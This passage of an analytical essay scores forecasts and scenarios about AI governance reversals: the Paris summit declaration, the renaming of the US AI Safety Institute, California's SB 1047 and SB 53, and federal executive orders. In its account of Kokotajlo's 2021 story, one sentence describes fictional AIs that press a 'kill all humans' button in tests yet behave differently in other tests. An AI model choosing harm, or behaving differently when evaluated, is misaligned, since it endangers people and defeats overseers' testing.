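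The most useful forecast came that same week, in Transformer's *Leaked*. The newsletter had obtained a draft statement dated 30 January, and said American officials looked unlikely to sign it because of its language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. It also reported low expectations that the draft would be substantially revised. Both judgements were correct. Under the intelligence agencies' definitions, "unlikely" means 20–45%, so the forecast on whether the United States would sign has a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.20.

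Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing would not be in the new US administration's interests if the final text was similar to the draft, and that the UK should then "strongly consider also declining". Nobody else seems to have raised the possibility of a British refusal in print, but Bradley was giving advice rather than forecasting. The researcher Daniel Eth also gave advice, in a comment Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, writing that the United States should not sign if the reports about the draft were true.

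### Foresight or reading the programme

The safety paragraph in the leaked draft is identical to the one that governments adopted. The same paragraph appears in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note of 7 February in which the Council of the European Union sent member states the statement "to be adopted" in Paris. Anyone who predicted on 8 February that the declaration would say little about safety deserves little credit, because the text was already available.

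Everything written after the renaming should also be discounted as a forecast, though less heavily. By the end of January the agenda was public too. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), a page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed the programme and the main deliverables. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes. A preview that described the summit as broader and more commercial than Bletchley was accurate, but it mostly repeated what the hosts had said.

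Berger's rationale is probably the best example of foresight about the summit's direction, because it seems to predate the new name and was based on French incentives. Unfortunately, the question attached to it was very hard to resolve.

The extent of the summit's change was harder to predict than its direction, and specialists judged it badly. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the AI safety community expected the organisers to respect what Bletchley had started, even if priorities shifted. "They were wrong," he concludes, and he says that he was among the many who underestimated the speed and scale of the change. Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around Paris. His admission is more credible than a claim to have foreseen the change, since he gains nothing by it. It also suggests that a forecaster could have read the agenda correctly and still been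 surprised by the summit.

The other open question was whether everyone would sign the declaration. During the summit, International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* noted that Macron's team was playing down the declaration's importance, and inferred that they did not expect everyone to sign. The inference was sharp, but it came at most a day before the outcome was known.

### Measuring emphasis

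There is no obvious way to measure emphasis. One option is to count words, and Kraus does this to good effect, finding that "safety" never appears in a statement on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued a few months after Paris. But the same method is misleading for the Paris statement, which uses "safety" four times and "innovation" three. A forecasting question that compared those counts would have resolved in favour of safety, even though one of the four uses is in the name of the Bletchley summit and another is in a list of topics that deserve reflection.

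Other measures give different answers, so forecasters would have needed to know in advance which measure the judge would use. Investment was overwhelmingly the main emphasis by money announced, and almost as clearly by attention in the leaders' speeches. If the side events count, safety was a lively subject all week, and CSIS describes experts discussing loss of control at some of them. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that competition had become lawmakers' guiding concern but that safety was still part of the final communiqué.

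Loaded words such as "weakened" add a further difficulty. Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, saw the same change as Wildeford, but they called it "a welcome shift" away from rhetoric about existential threats, while he thought the summit had failed at its main job. They could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether the summit had "weakened" anything.

An earlier Metaculus question asked whether top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". It attracted 43 forecasters and resolved No. Since even the summit devoted to safety did not meet that standard, a No on the same question for Paris would have been weak evidence of a change of direction.

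### Two questions that could have been resolved

Nobody seems to have opened a market on who would sign in Paris. The nearest Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, concerned a treaty between the United States and China, and a voluntary statement would not have counted. Manifold users had written simple questions about the Bletchley summit before it took place, though. *Markets by Tom DAVID* includes one on whether China would be invited, with 29 traders, and one on whether it would decline, with 37. Each drew about three times as many people as Berger's question.

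A question on American support could have read: "Will the United States appear as a signatory of the leaders' statement of the AI Action Summit, on an official government website, by 28 February 2025?" Signing with written reservations would count as Yes, but praising the statement in a speech would not. If leaders adopted no statement, the question would resolve No. The United States did not sign, so the question would have resolved No.

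That result was far from inevitable when France took on the summit. The United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so a forecaster relying on precedent would have been confident that it would sign again. The probabilities below are illustrative, except for the range in the last row. The second row assumes that Harris and Trump were equally likely to win the election, with a 95% chance of signing under Harris and 40% under Trump.

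| When, and on what basis | Chance that the US signs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024, from the two earlier summits | 90% | 0.81 |
| Eve of the election, averaging over the winner | 67.5% | 0.46 |
| After Trump's victory | 40% | 0.16 |
| After the leak, taking "unlikely" literally | 20–45% | 0.04–0.20 |

The 40% may have been reasonable despite the administration's hostility to international rules. In February 2026, after declining to sign the Paris declaration, the United States joined the UK and China in endorsing the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

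A second question could have tested the safety content directly: "Will the leaders' statement define thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, or set a date for defining them?" Governments had raised the subject at Seoul, so the question would have measured whether they followed through. An annex to the statement would have counted, but not a company's pledge. This question would also have resolved No, and after the leak it should have traded at a few per cent.

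The first question alone would have been a poor measure of the turn from safety. American officials reportedly wanted existential risk kept out of the text, and they seem to have refused to sign partly over diversity and the environment. France might have won their signature by putting even less about safety in the statement, and a Yes would then have looked like continuity with Bletchley.

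## Forecasts of what followed the reversals

Forecasters correctly thought that Trump would probably revoke Biden's AI order and that Newsom would probably veto SB 1047, with Metaculus ending at 88.5% on the revocation and a Manifold market at 77% on the veto. They were far less sure about the consequences. The US AI Safety Institute stayed open when Trump revoked the order, although some people had bet that it would close, and forecasters still disagreed about the institute once they knew what the government had done. A year after the veto, Newsom signed another frontier AI safety bill by the same senator.

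### Renamed or shut down

The Manifold market *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* was originally about whether Trump would shut down the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Its creator reworded it to avoid arguments about whether a closure was Trump's doing, and ruled that a budget passed by Congress with no money for the institute would count as announcing a shutdown, but a president's budget request would not. A trader asked how the market would resolve if the government renamed the institute or moved its work elsewhere, but the creator seems never to have answered.

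In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation" while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

A copy of Manifold's page made some time after that announcement shows a price of 48%. By then traders were guessing how somebody at Manifold would describe the government's action, rather than forecasting the action itself. Against the eventual No, 48% has a Brier score of 0.23, but the copy could date from any point between June 2025 and January 2026, and the score would not measure foresight. The argument increased trading, from a total of 7,400 mana when the copy was made to about 43,000 by the end.

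A moderator resolved the market No on 21 January 2026, reasoning that CAISI looked like a restructured version of the same organisation. One trader objected that a moderator shouldn't settle such a subjective question, and that Yes was arguably closer to the spirit of the question because the centre was no longer devoted to safety. The trader wanted Manifold to wait for the market's creator to resolve it or cancel the bets. Someone replied that much of CAISI's published mission was the old institute's safety work, including agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

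Seven months earlier, another market had resolved the opposite way on the same facts. Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* was to resolve Yes if the institute closed down during Trump's second term. A trader asked for a Yes because the institute had a new name and had lost its director, and was told "OK, sure." Other users complained, including one who knew a member of a standards committee there who was carrying on as before. A defender of the Yes resolution compared the change to taking a car apart and building a boat from the pieces, after which the car no longer exists even if some of its parts do.

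The market's creator said they had really wanted to know whether the institute would stop working on existential risk, and was unsure whether to change the result, which remained Yes. On the same day in June, the creator of a market about the institute's funding decided that money for CAISI would count.

| Manifold question | Treatment of the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will a shutdown be announced in 2025? | The same organisation, restructured | No |
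| Will the institute cease to exist under Trump? | The institute is gone | Yes |
| Will its funding rise in the 2026 fiscal year? | CAISI is its successor | Depends on CAISI's budget |

The first market resolved No and the second resolved Yes, but No seems the better answer to both. The two results could be consistent, since an organisation could cease to exist without anyone announcing a shutdown, but the people who resolved the markets gave conflicting reasons. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had agreements with CAISI to test their models for national security risks before release, which is close to what the institute had existed to do.

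### A public bet and a change of mind

People had good reason to think the institute would close. Transformer wrote after the election that much of American AI governance, including the institute, was based on Biden's order. Fortune (2025) reported in February on planned layoffs that put the institute's future in doubt. Almost all of its staff were probationary employees, who are easier for the government to dismiss, and a memo from the federal personnel office had seemed to direct agencies to fire such employees. The Foundation for American Innovation called this an existential threat to the institute, though one that did not materialize.

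After the revocation, Manifold user Robert Cousineau said the institute would probably close soon, and he bet accordingly. He argued that Biden's order had established the institute and Trump had rescinded that order. Two bills in Congress would have given the institute its own basis in law, but neither had passed.

He later sold his shares at a modest profit. The institute was less directly tied to the order than he had thought, because the Commerce Department had set it up to help carry out the order and could keep it without the order. He also thought there would have been some news by then if the institute were ending.

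That second reason is easy to underrate. Suppose a trader is 70% sure the institute will close, and thinks a closure would have a 30% chance of staying out of the news for the first few weeks. If the institute is staying open, it's nearly certain that there will be no news of a closure. By Bayes' rule, a few weeks without such news should cut the odds of closure from about 2.3:1 to 0.7:1, which lowers the probability from 70% to about 41%.

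Cousineau now expected, "without much confidence", that Trump would reorganise and rebrand the institute under a new executive order that stressed faster progress and military uses. Although he was wrong about the executive order, he was right about the rebranding, which makes this one of the better forecasts of what followed a reversal. Even someone who foresaw the renaming exactly, however, would not have known which way to bet on Manifold.

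Other traders were less worried about a shutdown in the near future. Manifold's *Will Paul Christiano remain US Head of AI Safety for a year?* concerned Christiano's job leading the institute's safety work, and would resolve No if the institute shut down before 16 April 2025. A copy saved on 3 April shows an 80% chance that he would stay. Traders therefore gave a shutdown in the next two weeks at most a 20% chance, and probably much less, since he might have left for other reasons.

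Very few forecasts about the institute survive from before the election. One is Manifold's funding market, *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), which had nine traders and stood at 34% in a copy saved on 20 September 2024. It had fallen to 26% in a copy from July 2025. Neither figure shows how likely traders thought a closure was, because the market would have resolved No if the institute's budget had been frozen or if the institute had been abolished.

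### The reporting duty

Unlike the institute, the reporting duty in Biden's order did not outlast the order. On 11 December 2023, nine days after Trump pledged to cancel the order, Metaculus opened *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2023), which asked whether the duty would survive to the end of 2025. Under the criteria, reproduced on Manifold's mirror of the question, it would resolve yes only if federal rules on 31 December 2025 required the same reports as Biden's order from every company training a dual-use model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither a voluntary scheme nor a state law would count.

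This question about a consequence was well designed, with a date, a condition and a precise test. No forecast made before the election seems to survive. The surviving figures come from November 2025, when the duty had been gone for more than nine months and the federal government had not replaced it. The table scores them against an outcome of No.

| Forecast, November 2025 | Chance that the duty is in place | Brier score |
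|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, original question | 3% | 0.001 |
| Metaculus, original question as listed on 1 November | 5% | 0.003 |
| Manifold mirror | 12% | 0.014 |
| Metaculus, one-day repost | 15% | 0.023 |

Forecasters deserve little credit for the excellent scores, since they needed only to know the news. The 15% figure is odd. Metaculus had reposted the question for one day and allowed bots to take part, and 106 forecasters entered a probability. Perhaps some of them had missed the revocation, or thought Congress might still act in the last two months of the year.

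In 2024 a forecaster could have reached a low number without much expertise. If Trump won, the duty could survive in two ways:

$$P(\text{survives}) = P(\text{not revoked}) + P(\text{revoked}) \times P(\text{replaced in full})$$

If we keep the earlier illustrative 90% chance that he would keep his promise, and assume a 5% chance that something equally demanding would then replace the duty, the forecast is 14.5%. That is the 10% chance that he would break the promise plus the 4.5% chance that he would keep it and a replacement would follow. Even that forecast would have scored 0.02.

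The 5% could reasonably have been lower. In December 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights article *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* said that one of Trump's most pointed criticisms of the order was aimed at the reporting duty. It also argued that both presidents had called for transparency, and that conservatives who feared biased models would need some oversight of how companies trained them. That supported keeping some disclosure, but hardly reports on weights and red-teaming.

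The institute outlasted the duty because their legal positions differed. The duty rested on an instruction in the order itself, as Brookings noted, while the institute was an office with staff, a parent agency and some money from Congress. A forecaster who asked what would remain without the order could have distinguished the two, as Cousineau eventually did.

### California's second bill

Saved copies of Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* show a probability of 51% on 31 January and 47% on 8 June, with only 110 mana traded in between. The market resolved Yes on 4 October, after Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53. The two prices have Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.28, so on average traders did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

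Loose wording may have contributed to the uncertainty. The criteria on Manifold's page began by accepting any new law focused on "AI safety or AI regulation", but then required a bill primarily about safety, with AI labs and evaluations among the examples. Newsom had signed 17 AI bills the year before, so on the first reading Yes was almost certain. On the second, traders had to estimate both whether the legislature would pass a suitable bill and whether Newsom would accept it:

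$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{suitable bill passes}) \times P(\text{Newsom signs it})$$

CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed about 18% of the bills passed in the final days of the 2024 session. If traders therefore gave him an 82% chance of signing a suitable bill, a price of 47% implied a 57% chance that one would pass. If they thought he was only 50% likely to sign a bill that big technology companies opposed, the same price implied a 94% chance. The price alone cannot show whether traders doubted the legislature or the governor.

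There was reason to doubt both that the bill would pass and that Newsom would sign it. On 27 August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that a committee vote two days later could end Wiener's effort for a second straight year, and that he was still negotiating with the bill's opponents. The bill passed, but on 18 September, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) still described a dilemma for the governor, who had until 13 October to decide.

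At that point, the ordinary veto rate would have been a good guide. An 82% forecast of a signature has a Brier score of 0.03. The same method had failed on SB 1047, where an 85% forecast of a signature scored 0.72. Someone who relied on veto rates in both years would have averaged 0.38, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% both times.

### What the veto message revealed

SB 53 kept the idea that developers of the largest models should tell the public something about their safety measures, but it dropped most of what had made SB 1047 burdensome.

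| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write and follow a protocol | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
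| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's veto message had given forecasters a useful clue that he would sign some AI safety law. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that California might need its own law, which a governor determined to block such laws had no need to say. But politicians do soften refusals with promises, and he did not commit to acting in 2025. The message would justify a forecast somewhat above 50% for that year, but probably not 90%.

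Newsom's veto message was a much worse guide to what the law would contain. He complained that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller models, which, read literally, implied that the next bill would cover them in risky settings. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test based on company revenue, so if anything it focused more on the biggest developers. Newsom signed it anyway, and Good Judgment Open quotes him calling it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation".

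Newsom's praise for "more surgical" bills at the Dreamforce conference had been more informative, because it suggested that he would accept a law with the same target but lighter requirements. This also somewhat supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the stated reason for the veto was not the real one.

### Federal rules, 2025 and 2026

Eleven days after Trump revoked Biden's order, Manifold listed a 41% chance that the United States would regulate AI development by the end of the year, according to the same copy of 31 January 2025 that put California at 51%. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* required a law or executive order intended to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. No such law or order followed, so the 41% forecast has a Brier score of 0.17. The price may not have been updated since before the inauguration,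 a common problem in markets that few people watch.

Forecasters elsewhere were more realistic by the end. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* closed with a crowd forecast of 1% for a federal AI law in 2025, and no such law passed. The crowd made that forecast at the last minute, when Congress had clearly run out of time to pass one.

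The most active question about 2026 is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* It resolves Yes if a federal law or executive order places at least one new safety requirement on a private company because of its models' general capabilities. Mandatory evaluations or incident reports would count, but rules about privacy, copyright or government purchasing would not.

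| Copy saved | Site | Forecasters | Chance of Yes | Brier score if No | Brier score if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Manifold, small market | 3 | 37% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 9 May 2026 | Manifold, larger market | 34 | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus | 820 | 21% | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The 37% on Manifold's small market barely counts as a market price, since its traders had exchanged only 31 mana in total. It was also hard to reconcile with longer-range forecasts. On 18 August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) listed a 35% chance that Washington would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and by 1 November the figure was 25%. Manifold's question accepts a wider range of requirements, so its probability could in principle be higher, but 37% still looks strange given that it covers only 2026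 and the 25% covers more than three years.

In May, news briefly made Yes look more likely. The White House was studying a system for vetting new models, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had floated the idea of approving them as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to its comments on Manifold's larger market, an automated trader had earlier put the chance of Yes at 12%, on the grounds that an administration that had revoked Biden's order and was fighting state AI laws would not impose safety rules of its own. After the news, it raised its estimate to 45% and switched to buying Yes at about 31%.

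By its account, the price had already risen 12.4 points, from 18.6% to 31%. That move corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, well below the 3.4 that Polymarket's traders had implied for Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce. The smaller update was sensible, because a White House study is weaker evidence than a governor speaking about a bill on his own desk. Another user, who held an emotional hedge, was delighted to see the odds of being wrong go up.

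On Polymarket, traders could bet on legislation alone. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 28% on 14 May, in a copy kept by another website, with about $98,000 traded. That is close to Manifold's 26%, but the two questions differ. Polymarket's excludes executive orders and accepts a ban on using AI in certain applications, which Metaculus' criteria would usually rule out. Its 2025 version had drawn $128,900 and resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*

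Trump signed the expected order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. CSIS describes its provisions on sharing models as "purely voluntary". *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) likewise says that participating developers are "asked" to provide access. Developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days.

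The order did not meet the criteria because it made a request rather than imposing a requirement. Metaculus left the question open and listed "Watered down EO" among the reasons for a lower forecast. As a reason for a higher one, it listed a late-June report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, though this was also a request. The forecasters who gave Yes a low probability had correctly expected the administration to prefer persuasion, even after the vetting proposal made compulsion look possible.

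The administration continued in the same way after July. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, though the official who confirmed it gave no details. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord on 29 September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president's remarks point towards No, but the question runs until the end of December 2026, and a single binding duty based on a model's general capabilities would be enough for a Yes.

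## What AI scenarios written before the reversals said about governance

Some writers tried to describe the middle of the 2020s as a whole instead of forecasting single events. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, published a story about the years 2022 to 2026. In October 2023 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) described five versions of 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued at book length in June 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was close.

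Regulation plays a small part in Kokotajlo's story and GO-Science's scenarios, and neither includes any of the three reversals. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take far more control of AI than Biden's executive order had given it.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo wrote the story *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He explains that he wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He wanted the story to be as realistic as he could make it. He gave no probability for the story as a whole or for its political events.

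The story touches on American electoral politics in a sentence about propaganda, where campaigns use AI to find out which articles shift people's opinions "in the lead-up to Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate, three years after the story was written, but she lost. In the story, no AI policy follows from her victory.

In the scenario, governments act on AI in two ways. By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2026 various countries have rules against AI-driven propaganda, but the rules are "patchwork" and "often poorly enforced". Some apply to Facebook but not to the New York Times, or to advertisers but not to political campaigns. California's election deepfake laws were rules of roughly this kind. Newsom signed them in the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and a federal judge blocked most of one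 of them within weeks.

Kokotajlo's August 2021 story includes no executive order on AI, no state AI bill and no AI summit. Biden's order came two years later, so Kokotajlo would have had to predict the order itself before he could predict its revocation.

He did give reasons why pressure for safety rules might be weak. In his scenario for 2024, AI systems make only obvious mistakes, which companies quickly correct, so the public isn't alarmed. In 2025, researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in tests, but hardly anyone is shocked because the same systems behave completely differently in other tests. By 2026, Western governments can barely act because their politicians are themselves products of a polarised internet. In reality, governments wrote safety rules within about two years of the essay, and some of those governments later changed course.

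Kokotajlo was much closer on the size of training runs, which later mattered to the law. He guessed that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its biggest model that July. Both figures are below the 10^26 at which Biden's reporting duty and SB 1047 would normally have applied. But readers could not have learned from his essay that governments would write laws around such a number.

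### Five British futures without British policy

GO-Science wanted officials to be able to test their plans against several possible futures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first version on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed his executive order on AI and a week before the Bletchley summit (DSIT, *Frontier AI*, 2023).

The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes how GO-Science built its scenarios. With advice from more than 70 experts, the office picked five subjects that were both important and hard to foresee: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each subject had two extreme outcomes, such as high or low cooperation, which gave 32 combinations. GO-Science discarded those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and chose the final five with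 the help of an expert vote. It then scored each of these from 1 to 5 on every subject.

| Scenario for 2030 | Relations between countries | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Cyberattacks lead to conflict between blocs | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Countries race to develop AI before their rivals | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Blocs take different approaches | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Some cooperation on safety, then a new "dash for AI" | 2 |
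| AI Disappoints | Countries grow more willing to cooperate late in the decade | 3 |

No scenario scores above 3. The way GO-Science chose the scenarios could explain this, so it may not show foresight about Paris. The experts thought that high cooperation fitted best with safe, widely used AI. GO-Science had decided to leave out futures that were "largely benign or favourable", which probably excluded most of the cooperative ones.

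In the Knife's Edge scenario, governments first cooperate on safety and then compete, which is roughly what happened. But they start competing in 2030, after a company claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. France changed the summit's emphasis in 2025, when no company had made a widely accepted claim of that kind.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* deliberately leaves new regulation out of its scenarios. In the version published before the Bletchley summit, GO-Science explained that it had "avoided introducing new government interventions" so that readers could test their own in a future where those measures did not already exist.

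That is a good reason for leaving out British laws but a weaker one for leaving out American decisions, because the full report excluded only action by the UK government. To a British official, a US president's cancellation of a safety order is an outside event, like a chip shortage, and GO-Science included chip shortages in its scenarios. Cancelling an order is also not a new intervention.

GO-Science had a precedent for such reversals. Its full report notes, in discussing whether countries will keep cooperating, that the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he revoked the AI order. The report does not connect the first withdrawal or the return to the presidential elections that led to them. It discusses elections only as a target for AI-generated disinformation, and it cites France's plan to host the next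 AI summit as a sign that cooperation would continue.

The closest match to the 2025 reversals is "Global dissonance", one of the report's "wildcards", which are radical outcomes that officials can use as sudden shocks. In it, economic competition becomes so strong that "safety and sustainability are disregarded" while countries concentrate on building capability. GO-Science considered its wildcards possible but not likely by 2030. That judgement is hard to score because the Paris summit matched only one part of this wildcard, which also includes a large rise in malicious use and a rush by each country to build its own chip supply.

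The public could not have used the wildcard as a warning, because GO-Science did not publish the full report, dated January 2024, until 28 April 2025. The January date seems roughly right, since the text describes Sweden as about to join NATO, which it did in March 2024.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written after the reversals, gives the American shift from safety to a "growth-first" approach as one reason the old set of scenarios needed replacing. Yet the office kept broadly the same list of uncertainties, again left out British policy, and declined to estimate how likely each scenario was. It also renamed "Safety" as "Security", as the government had done with its AI institute. One new scenario, "Augmented Growth", has working international standards and strong cooperation, so the new set allows for more cooperation than the one written for Bletchley, even though it was written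 after Paris.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner had the most information to work from. *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI would arrive by 2027, came out on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter's critique, *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). By then the California Senate had passed SB 1047, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order, and governments were calling the Paris meeting an "action" summit.

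In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls plans for licensing frontier systems or setting safety standards well-intentioned but a "category error". He finds it insane to suppose that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Instead, he predicts, without giving a probability, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".

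Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists another prediction with a deadline. Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, unless they improved their security. Few people could ever resolve that question, because successful thefts of this kind tend to go undisclosed.

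Aschenbrenner argued that as AI grew more powerful, officials would come to see it as they had once seen the atomic bomb and would take charge of it. If he was right, a veto in California or a change of president would make little difference in the end. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable*, grants that companies will spend enough to reach AGI and that armed forces will need it, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. That objection seems right, since the United States depends on fighter jets but buys them from private companies.

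*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard on a personal website, found that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure claims it examined had come true, gained support or were on track by 21 May 2026. Most of his political proposals had made no progress, or policy had moved in the opposite direction. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and the US had loosened export controls. The government had also not used the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose a reporting duty, to set up a national project.

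However, an unadopted proposal is not a failed forecast, and the 2027–28 deadline for a government project has not passed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model led officials to reconsider their hostility to AI safety, about a year after Vance dismissed the subject in Paris. Trump's June 2026 order still let companies decide whether to share their models, which is far less government control than a Manhattan Project would involve.

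### The same questions for each work

The table puts the same questions to each work. In GO-Science's column, "scenarios" means the five main ones.

| Question | Kokotajlo, 2021 | GO-Science, 2023–24 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules or meetings appear? | Chip export controls, rules on propaganda | Voluntary US company commitments, the EU's AI Act, Bletchley and the next summit, all as background | Licensing and safety standards, which he dismisses |
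| Can a government withdraw its rules? | Not discussed | Not in the scenarios; the background has the climate agreement | A federal project would overtake them |
| Does an election change AI policy? | No, although Harris wins one | Not in the scenarios | The 2027–28 forecast does not depend on one |
| Is there a date for a policy change? | Chip controls by 2024, patchwork rules by 2026 | None | A government project by 2027–28 |
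| Is there a probability? | None for policy | None for the scenarios; wildcards "not likely" | None |

State law, the subject of the first reversal, does not appear in Kokotajlo's story or GO-Science's five scenarios. The omission is not a wrong prediction that Newsom would sign SB 1047, but anyone looking for policy advice would have found almost nothing in either work about whether safety rules would last.

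The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, does not belong in the comparison because Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit and too late to predict the three reversals.

### When "not a prediction" is a fair defence

GO-Science stresses that scenarios are meant to test whether a plan would survive in several different futures, not to predict which future will happen. A scenario can therefore serve its purpose even if it doesn't come true.

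Suppose a British regulator in 2024 planned to rely on the safety test results that American developers had to give Washington under Biden's order. An official who tested this plan against a scenario with little international cooperation would have asked what would happen if the results stopped coming. The regulator might then have arranged its own tests, which would have left it better prepared when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, even though no scenario mentioned him.

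But preparation costs money, and a regulator can't prepare for everything. If a fallback costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth buying when the probability p of needing it satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the regulator's own tests cost £1 million and losing the American results would cost it £20 million, the tests are worth having as a fallback when the probability of losing those results is above 5%. A scenario that only makes the loss seem plausible may be enough to justify them. If the tests cost £10 million, the threshold is 50%, and the regulator needs a forecast of how likely the loss is.

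GO-Science argues in its 2026 report that deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, can't be resolved by "calculating probabilities". This is reasonable for questions like what superintelligence would do to the economy, but much less convincing for the fate of Biden's order, which depended mainly on an election that traders were pricing every day.

The defence is also harder to use for a writer who describes the future they consider most likely. Kokotajlo presented his story as his central expectation by titling an early copy of his essay *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He also wrote that he knew of no equally detailed future that seemed clearly more plausible.

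He also wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly. The two statements are compatible, since a long story will usually turn out wrong as a whole even if each step is the best guess. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo regards scenarios as a useful complement to ordinary forecasting because working out the details can show that an idea is more or less plausible than it seemed.

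The essay's line about Harris was a miss, but it would be unfair to call the whole essay wrong just because its full story did not happen. Even the Harris line was not necessarily a bad forecast, because with many possible winners three years ahead, even the most likely one can have a probability well below 50%.

Aschenbrenner presented his government project as a prediction, so he can't defend it as only a scenario. He called his main claim "descriptive" and thought it would come true whether people liked it or not. Some later scenario writers also said they were making predictions. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as a "best guess" in a summary that begins with the words "We predict", according to a copy posted by Manuel, a forum user.

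### Judging a scenario afterwards

Psychologists have found several reasons to distrust the impression that an old scenario "got it right". In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published a study of students who had estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Someone who rereads GO-Science's "Global dissonance" after Paris may similarly find its warning clearer than it was.

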